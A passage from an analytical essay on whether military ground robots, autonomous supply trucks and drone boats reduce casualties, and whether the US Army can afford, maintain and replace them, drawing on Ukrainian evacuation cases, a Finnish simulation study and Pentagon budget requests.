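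Farther back, trucks carry the supplies. The Army aims to field its first autonomous heavy logistics trucks in fiscal 2027 if the budget allows, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY ‘27*. Forterra and Carnegie Robotics were competing to supply the driving system. Driving these trucks is easier to automate than driving a scout vehicle because they use roads, and in a convoy the software can follow the truck ahead. In a hypothetical convoy of ten trucks with two soldiers in each, 20 people are at risk. Putting a crew in only the first truck reduces that to two, but the Army then needs a plan for the other nine trucks when the first is hit.

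Distance from the operator matters less for supply than for an attack. In one Army demonstration of ship-to-shore resupply, an operator in Arizona steered a ground vehicle to a waiting Humvee from 3,000 miles away (U.S. Army's *Redefining logistics*), though no jamming of the link was reported. The 82nd Airborne's supply runs in March are better evidence because they were part of an exercise against a live opponent.

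### Boats for the Pacific

The watercraft unit that Gen. LaNeve ordered in October would apply the same idea to islands. Seck (2026) reports in *US Army wants up to 100 drone boats to fill watercraft gap* that the Army had about 70 vessels in the Pacific in 2024, down from 134 in 2018, and that less than 40 percent of them were fit for their missions. The general in charge of Army supply in the Pacific wants an autonomous vessel to test as early as the summer of 2027, and then a fleet of 30 to 100.

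If the test boat arrives on time, the Army will have a little over a year to try it, buy more and meet its fiscal 2028 deadline. Its experience with autonomous boats is limited so far. They helped escort a crewed Army vessel in a June 2026 exercise in the Philippines (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise*), but escorting a ship doesn't test whether a boat can land cargo on a beach.

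Uncrewed boats would spare sailors long, dangerous crossings, though someone would still have to unload the boats on a beach that the enemy may be watching. They also may not improve the fleet's poor readiness, because small faults that a crew would fix at sea would have to wait until the boat reached port. The Army's logistics staff plans to service boats according to measured wear instead of the calendar, and to train its mariners to control and defend robotic vessels (U.S. Army's *Army G-4 Charts the Course for Autonomous Watercraft* (2026)).

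### Carrying the wounded

Evacuation uses many of the same vehicles as supply, but the trip can kill the patient. Most Ukrainian evacuation robots are cargo carriers with an open metal box. In Euromaidan Press' *Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation*, battalion commander Andrei Kushniarou says two of his soldiers don't fit in the box. The Maul has an armored capsule instead and has completed dozens of successful missions. The car-sized robot can carry three casualties, and the US Army wants room for at least two.

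With no medic aboard, a patient on his back may choke if he vomits, and no one can raise a broken leg or tighten a tourniquet. A medic can still talk to him remotely. *Rescue of Private "Spartak"* (ArmyInform, 2026) describes an evacuation through a mined area that took five hours and 15 minutes, during which a Ukrainian battalion kept in contact through an audio system in the robot's capsule. A robot can also stop at another position for treatment on the way. Sometimes the patient needs treatment before he can be moved. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a soldier who needed more than a liter of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 km.

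The medical review *Unmanned aerial vehicles and pre-hospital emergency medicine* cites a study that found many military casualties need no critical treatment during evacuation. This supports sending stable patients alone, but the review is about aircraft, and a patient who is stable for a short flight may not remain stable for five hours on a rough track.

Still, the alternative in Ukraine is often no evacuation, and some wounded soldiers wait weeks or months. A robot carried one soldier out of a Russian-held settlement 33 days after his injury. It was the seventh attempt, and his rescuers had already lost several robots, including four from neighboring units (Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*). A volunteer doctor quoted by Euromaidan Press said that many patients lost limbs mainly because tourniquets were left on during long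 waits.

The head of ground robots in the Khartiia Brigade called robotic evacuation "a last resort" for cases with no safer option (Militarnyi, *Ground Robotic System of Ukraine’s 13th Khartiia Brigade Saves Wounded Infantryman*). Evacuation by air is newer. A video from October 2026 shows a large drone lifting out a wounded soldier, which would be a world first (Newdick, 2026, *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield*). Months earlier, a Ukrainian drone specialist had said that heavy bomber drones last about ten flights. At that rate, a patient would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of going down with the drone.

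Armored ambulances will therefore remain necessary. Defense One's *Hegseth issues Army a lengthy to-do list* reports that in May 2025 a Pentagon official dismissed the Army's new armored carrier as "a box with tracks" whose job an autonomous vehicle could do. That may be true of hauling cargo, but some versions of the carrier are ambulances in which a medic can work. A Ukrainian company that makes both robots and armored vehicles says that robots don't replace armor, and Ukraine has an 80 percent shortage of armored vehicles for medical evacuation, according to *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (Mukhina, 2026).

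### A simulated test of evacuation robots

The most careful public data come from a Finnish study, *Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles* (Halme, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). In it, 470 participants, mostly conscripts, fought 44 skirmishes in a virtual environment. In each, a platoon with three evacuation robots close behind its line defended against a mechanized company. The robots took casualties to a collection point about 500 meters from the front.

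The enemy destroyed or damaged 70 of the 132 robots, or 53 percent. Soldiers began 46 evacuations across 20 of the skirmishes, and 22 of these, fewer than half, are known to have delivered the patient. Many of the others were unfinished when time ran out, and some of those patients might have arrived later. The paper gives a success rate of 81 percent because it counts only the 22 completed evacuations and the five that enemy fire or a breakdown interrupted.

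The experiment shows that small robots can sometimes fetch the wounded before a fight is over, and that an army should expect to lose many of the robots. It can't show that more patients would live, because the simulation didn't model injuries in enough detail, and the paper warns against inferring better survival. Human officers also steered the robots that were meant to be autonomous, and the simulation could revive killed operators.

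Halme and colleagues also cite a study of earlier battlefield deaths, which found that about 87 percent of the dead had died before reaching a medical facility. Three-quarters of those had wounds that nobody could have survived, so faster evacuation could have saved at most about a fifth of all the dead. The share may be higher in Ukraine, where people with survivable wounds wait weeks for evacuation.

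### Do robots save lives?

Col. Maksym Golubok, commander of the Khartiia Brigade, says every robot on the battlefield potentially saves a life, and an evacuation robot also saves the team that would have gone (Militarnyi's *Khartiia ground drone evacuates wounded soldier 12 km from the front line*). The robot does keep that team out of danger, but most teams would have come back. If a team of four has a one-in-ten chance of being hit, and a hit causes two casualties on average, each robot trip would prevent an average of 0.2 casualties rather than four, which adds up to 200 over a thousand trips.

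Using robots shifts some of the danger to other people. Soldiers at the front have to leave cover to load a patient or unload water, as they would with a truck. Engineers may have to help a robot out of a crater. The operators' signals can lead drones to their shelter or control vehicle. The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* says that evacuations work better with diversions and artillery support, which can expose more people.

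The table compares a month of 100 supply runs by truck and by robot, with invented numbers.

| Source of casualties | Trucks | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers: five trucks hit, two soldiers in each | 10 | 0 |
| Soldiers who recover stuck robots | 0 | 1 |
| Operators whose shelter the enemy finds | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **3** |

Robots prevent seven casualties here, but the total also depends on what the commander does with them. Suppose that without robots he would have given up an outpost because trucks couldn't reach it. With robots he keeps it, and its garrison loses eight soldiers a month. The total rises to 11, one more than with trucks. Holding the outpost may be the right decision, but the robots have helped him keep ground instead of reducing his losses. Something like this is likely in any army that is short of soldiers and under pressure to hold its line.

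Ukraine's mission counts aren't enough to establish whether robots save lives, because they don't include how many people died on similar runs before or how many people would have made these runs without robots. Survival rates for evacuated patients would also be misleading. They would understate the robots' benefit because robots often go when nothing else can, and overstate it because soldiers who live long enough for a robot to reach them have already survived the most dangerous hours. An army could learn much more by recording when each casualty was hit, how long he waited, how he was moved and whether he lived, including those who died before any evacuation reached them.

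## Can an army buy, maintain and replace enough of them?

Ukraine orders cheap ground robots by the thousand to replace the ones it loses. The United States could afford to do the same, but its robots cost far more, and by early December 2026 Congress had not approved most of the money the Pentagon wants for autonomous systems. Providing units with batteries, spare parts and people who can make repairs may be harder than finding the money.

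### The cost of a mission

If a vehicle costs C and fails to return from a share p of its missions, the army loses on average:

expected loss per mission = p × C

In an invented example, a $25,000 carrier that fails to return from one mission in five costs an average of $5,000 per mission to replace. A $3 million combat robot that fails to return from one mission in fifty costs $60,000. The combat robot lasts ten times as many missions but costs 12 times as much per mission, so to justify its cost it has to do something the carrier can't, such as destroy a tank.

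By this formula, armor that doubles the price has to more than halve the losses to save money. Suppose armor raises the carrier's price from $25,000 to $50,000 and cuts its losses from 20 percent of trips to 12 percent. The expected loss per trip rises from $5,000 to $6,000, so the armor is a bad purchase for hauling water. But the army also loses whatever the robot was carrying. With a load worth $40,000, the expected loss is $13,000 per trip for the plain carrier and $10,800 for the armored one. The armor pays for itself once the load is worth more than $12,500, so it is worth buying for carriers that evacuate wounded soldiers, whose lives any army should value far above that.

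If armor that adds $25,000 to the cost of a robot forces the enemy to use six $500 drones to destroy it instead of three, he spends an extra $1,500. Armor therefore works best against an enemy who is short of drones or pilots.

The value of self-driving equipment also depends on how many trips the robot survives. A $15,000 kit costs $3,000 per trip on a robot that lasts five trips, but only $300 on one that lasts 50. If the kit saves four hours of an operator's time on each trip, the army pays $750 per hour saved on the shorter-lived robot and $75 on the other. So unless the kit also helps the robot survive, for example by getting it home when an enemy jams the link, it makes more sense on a supply robot than on one that goes first into an ambush. This is a problem for the idea of having robots make first contact with the enemy, because the robots that most need autonomy would be the least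 likely to last.

### What ground robots cost

Few prices are public, and they don't always cover the same things. The US Army's contract for 624 S-METs, infantry load carriers from General Dynamics, was worth $162.4 million, or about $260,000 each. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that a Ukrainian carrier called the Odyssey cost $35,000, roughly a tenth of the price of an imported model. That implies about $350,000 for the import, which is a rough guide to European prices because Ukraine's imports by then included the Estonian THeMIS. The last column shows how long each robot must survive to match the cost per mission of the $25,000 carrier in the example.

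| Vehicle | Price | Missions per loss needed for a cost of $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Odyssey (Ukraine) | $35,000 | 7 |
| S-MET (US) | About $260,000 | 52 |
| Imported carrier in Ukraine | About $350,000 | 70 |
| Robotic combat vehicle (US, canceled) | About $3 million | 600 |

In early 2026, the average Ukrainian unit with ground robots completed about 64 missions a month. If it lost a robot on one mission in five, a rate invented here for illustration, it would need 13 replacements a month. These would cost about $450,000 at the Odyssey's price, $3.3 million at the S-MET's and $38 million at the RCV's. Ten such units would lose about 1,500 robots a year, which would cost about $400 million to replace at the S-MET's price.

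The Pentagon could find $400 million in a budget of around a trillion dollars, but it would have to give ground robots higher priority than it has so far. For fiscal 2026 it requested $210 million for autonomous ground systems, compared with $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels and $734 million for underwater systems, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*.

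### The $54 billion request

For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before, for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that tests and develops uncrewed systems for all the services. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The Pentagon requested the other $53.6 billion through a planned reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority.

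Less than a third of the $53.6 billion would buy machines. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the money as follows.

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed systems for air, sea and land | $16.9 billion |
| Defense against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supply sites, containers and transport | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets machines work together | $4.5 billion |
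| Personnel, training and exercises | $4.3 billion |

The overview has no separate figure for ground robots and focuses on small aerial drones. If ground systems got the same share of the equipment money as in the fiscal 2026 request, they would receive about $300 million. The $54 billion is therefore very weak evidence of whether the Army will be able to replace its ground robots.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives a separate figure, which can cause confusion, of $54.0 billion requested for autonomous and remotely operated systems in every domain. That total leaves out the $14.4 billion for defense against drones and includes money from elsewhere in the budget.

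By December 2026 the large request was very unlikely to pass. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). On November 23, Beinart (2026, *Coons*) reported that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, had said Congress was out of time to pass it.

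The regular spending bills contain far less. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion, spread across the services, according to its *Defense, 2027*. Even if that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would get about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted, though that would still be a large increase over $226 million.

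Neither bill had become law by December 3. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the government was running on stopgap funding due to expire on December 11 and the parties had not agreed on a full-year defense budget. A stopgap normally holds programs near the previous year's spending and blocks new ones, which makes it harder for the Army to meet its goal of having robots in its units by fiscal 2028.

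The senators also object to one-time money on principle. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that stopgap funding bills don't extend reconciliation funds, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The objection is especially strong for expendable machines, because an army that expects to lose robots every month needs to buy them every year, and a company won't build a second factory if its orders may stop.

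### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose in combat within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had apparently delivered only hundreds.

Replicator's supporters counted machines that the Pentagon had ordered or expected, although the original promise was to field them. In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, Maher (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who had directed the first part of Replicator, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones. Allen still considered the goal on track when he left. Officials told MeriTalk, a government technology outlet, that thousands more were on contract. Hegseth testified in June 2025 that Replicator had made "enormous strides towards delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, according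 to Responsible Statecraft.

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* bases its count of hundreds of systems on one former defense official. DefenseScoop (2025) reported similar estimates from several current and former officials, but the exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Hundreds is probably the right order of magnitude, since even Replicator's former director used the word. The Pentagon's inspector general examined whether the first systems met the needs of American forces in the Pacific, but that report is also classified, so nobody outside the government can tell how well the machines worked.

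Explanations for the delay differ. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) points to unsteady funding and the lack of a permanent home in the Pentagon. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article, blames unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks but gives no details. DAWG has since absorbed the program. Replicator's supporters also argue that it taught the Pentagon to buy faster, which may be true but has yet to be shown in the next program.

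Replicator offers only indirect evidence about ground robots, because the systems the Pentagon named publicly were mostly aircraft and boats. But it shows how far deliveries can fall behind orders.

### Keeping the robots running

Operation and support make up about 70 percent of the lifetime cost of American weapons in general, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. If a $260,000 carrier followed that pattern and its price made up the other 30 percent, the Army would spend roughly another $600,000 to operate and support it. The Army would avoid most of that expense if an enemy destroyed the robot on its fifth trip, but American robots will spend most of their lives in training, where they will wear out rather than be destroyed by an enemy.

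Power is the first daily problem. Electric robots are quiet and give off little heat, but someone has to charge them. Suppose a company has 20 robots that each use 5 kilowatt-hours a day. A 5-kilowatt generator would have to run for 20 hours to charge them all, and an enemy can hear it and see its heat. The company could charge spare batteries farther back, but then it needs more batteries and a way to bring them forward. It needs still more in winter, because cold reduces how far a robot can go on each charge. Diesel robots go farther and refuel quickly, but they are louder and give off more heat.

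Stocking spare parts can add as many working robots as buying more robots. Suppose a unit needs 20 working robots, and each runs for ten days between breakdowns. If a broken robot waits ten days for a part, it works half of the time, so the unit has to own 40. If the part arrives in two days, 24 are enough, which is 16 fewer. An army with few types of robot has an advantage because it has fewer kinds of parts to stock.

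When a $35,000 carrier breaks down near the enemy, no commander should risk soldiers to save it, but he can send another carrier to tow it. Suppose, again with invented odds, that the tow works half of the time and the second carrier has a one-in-five chance of being destroyed. On average, the army then saves $17,500 and loses $7,000 per attempt. The commander will feel much more pressure to send soldiers to recover a $3 million vehicle.

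Software also needs maintenance near the front, because the enemy changes its jamming and camouflage. An update that takes six months to reach a brigade may arrive after the problem has changed. Ziller blames his brigade's slow progress in connecting its drones and targeting software partly on the lack of engineers on site. He wants brigades to have dedicated technical support and the authority to buy equipment. His brigade's work didn't involve ground robots, but those rely on the same kinds of connections. A faulty local update could stop every robot in a brigade at once, so a unit should try each update on a few robots first.

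All this work takes trained technicians, and the Army has only just begun to produce them. No public record of an Army trial shows how often the ground robots broke down or how many spare parts they used over several months. A planner would learn more from those figures than from another successful breach.

### Parts from China

An army can't replace robots faster than its suppliers can get parts. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and about nine-tenths of the rare-earth magnets that go into electric motors. In October 2024, China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker, which then had to limit customers to one battery per drone. A war with China would presumably cut off these supplies altogether as American losses began to rise.

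Chinese parts help keep robot prices low, so replacing those parts will raise prices. An existing US law will bar the Pentagon from buying batteries from six Chinese companies, including the largest, starting in October 2027. That month begins fiscal 2028, the Army's deadline for its priority autonomous systems.

To address this, the Pentagon included $48.7 billion for critical minerals and $16.3 billion for weak points in the defense industry, including batteries, in its 2027 request. But both are in the reconciliation bill that Rogers doesn't expect to pass. Without the money, American manufacturers may have to pay more for parts or wait for them.

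### Buy now or wait?

The case for buying now is that soldiers learn by using the robots. A unit with 20 mediocre robots will find out how many batteries it needs, which parts break and whether its tactics make sense. An army that waits for a finished design may start its first war with robots its soldiers don't know how to repair. Early orders also help manufacturers learn and keep their workers and suppliers. Ukraine built its robotic units this way, with imperfect machines and constant changes.

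An army might wait to buy because the designs change so fast. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who helped present the Pentagon's budget, told reporters that "you're talking about innovation in terms of weeks" and that the Pentagon wouldn't buy one fixed design forever, according to DefenseScoop (2026). If the Army bought 5,000 robots in 2027, it might find in 2030 that an enemy could jam all of them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also warns against haste. It finds that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and recommends using mature technology to speed up delivery.

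The Pentagon's plan is a compromise. An official told Task & Purpose that DAWG would have up to five years to spend its money, with more spent at first and less later, to keep production lines open without making too many machines. The Senate committee wants steady funding but also warns against long contracts for designs that aren't mature. These positions are compatible if the Army commits to a yearly budget for ground robots without committing to a particular model.

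How many robots it should keep in storage depends mostly on how fast factories can expand:

stock needed = monthly losses × months until production catches up

If an army lost, for example, 600 robots a month and its factory needed six months to reach that rate from nothing, the army would need 3,600 robots in storage. If the factory needed only two months, 1,200 would be enough, and the army would have far fewer old robots to throw away when designs changed. Small orders every year keep the factory ready, so they can partly replace a large stock. An army can also buy a simple chassis that will last for years and replace the radio, cameras and computer as they age.

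A deadline can lead an army to buy the wrong things. In April 2025 Hegseth ordered the Army to field unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2025). A division could meet that order by fielding a few small drones, without any ground robots, spare parts or mechanics.

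### Can the losses be replaced?

The fourth assumption, that an army can replace the machines it loses, holds for Ukraine's cheap carriers as long as Chinese parts keep coming. The number of Ukrainian missions has grown month after month despite the losses, so replacements must be arriving.

For the United States, the assumption is plausible but unproven. At the S-MET's price, the country could pay to replace the losses of ten heavily engaged brigades without much strain, but it has never shown that it can build ground robots fast enough to do so, and Replicator's record with drones and boats is a reason for doubt. The assumption probably fails for any robot that costs millions, unless it survives hundreds of missions. Before the Army plans an attack around expendable robots, it should know how many the factory can deliver in the following month. If the factory can deliver only ten, commanders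 will start protecting their robots and sending soldiers first again.
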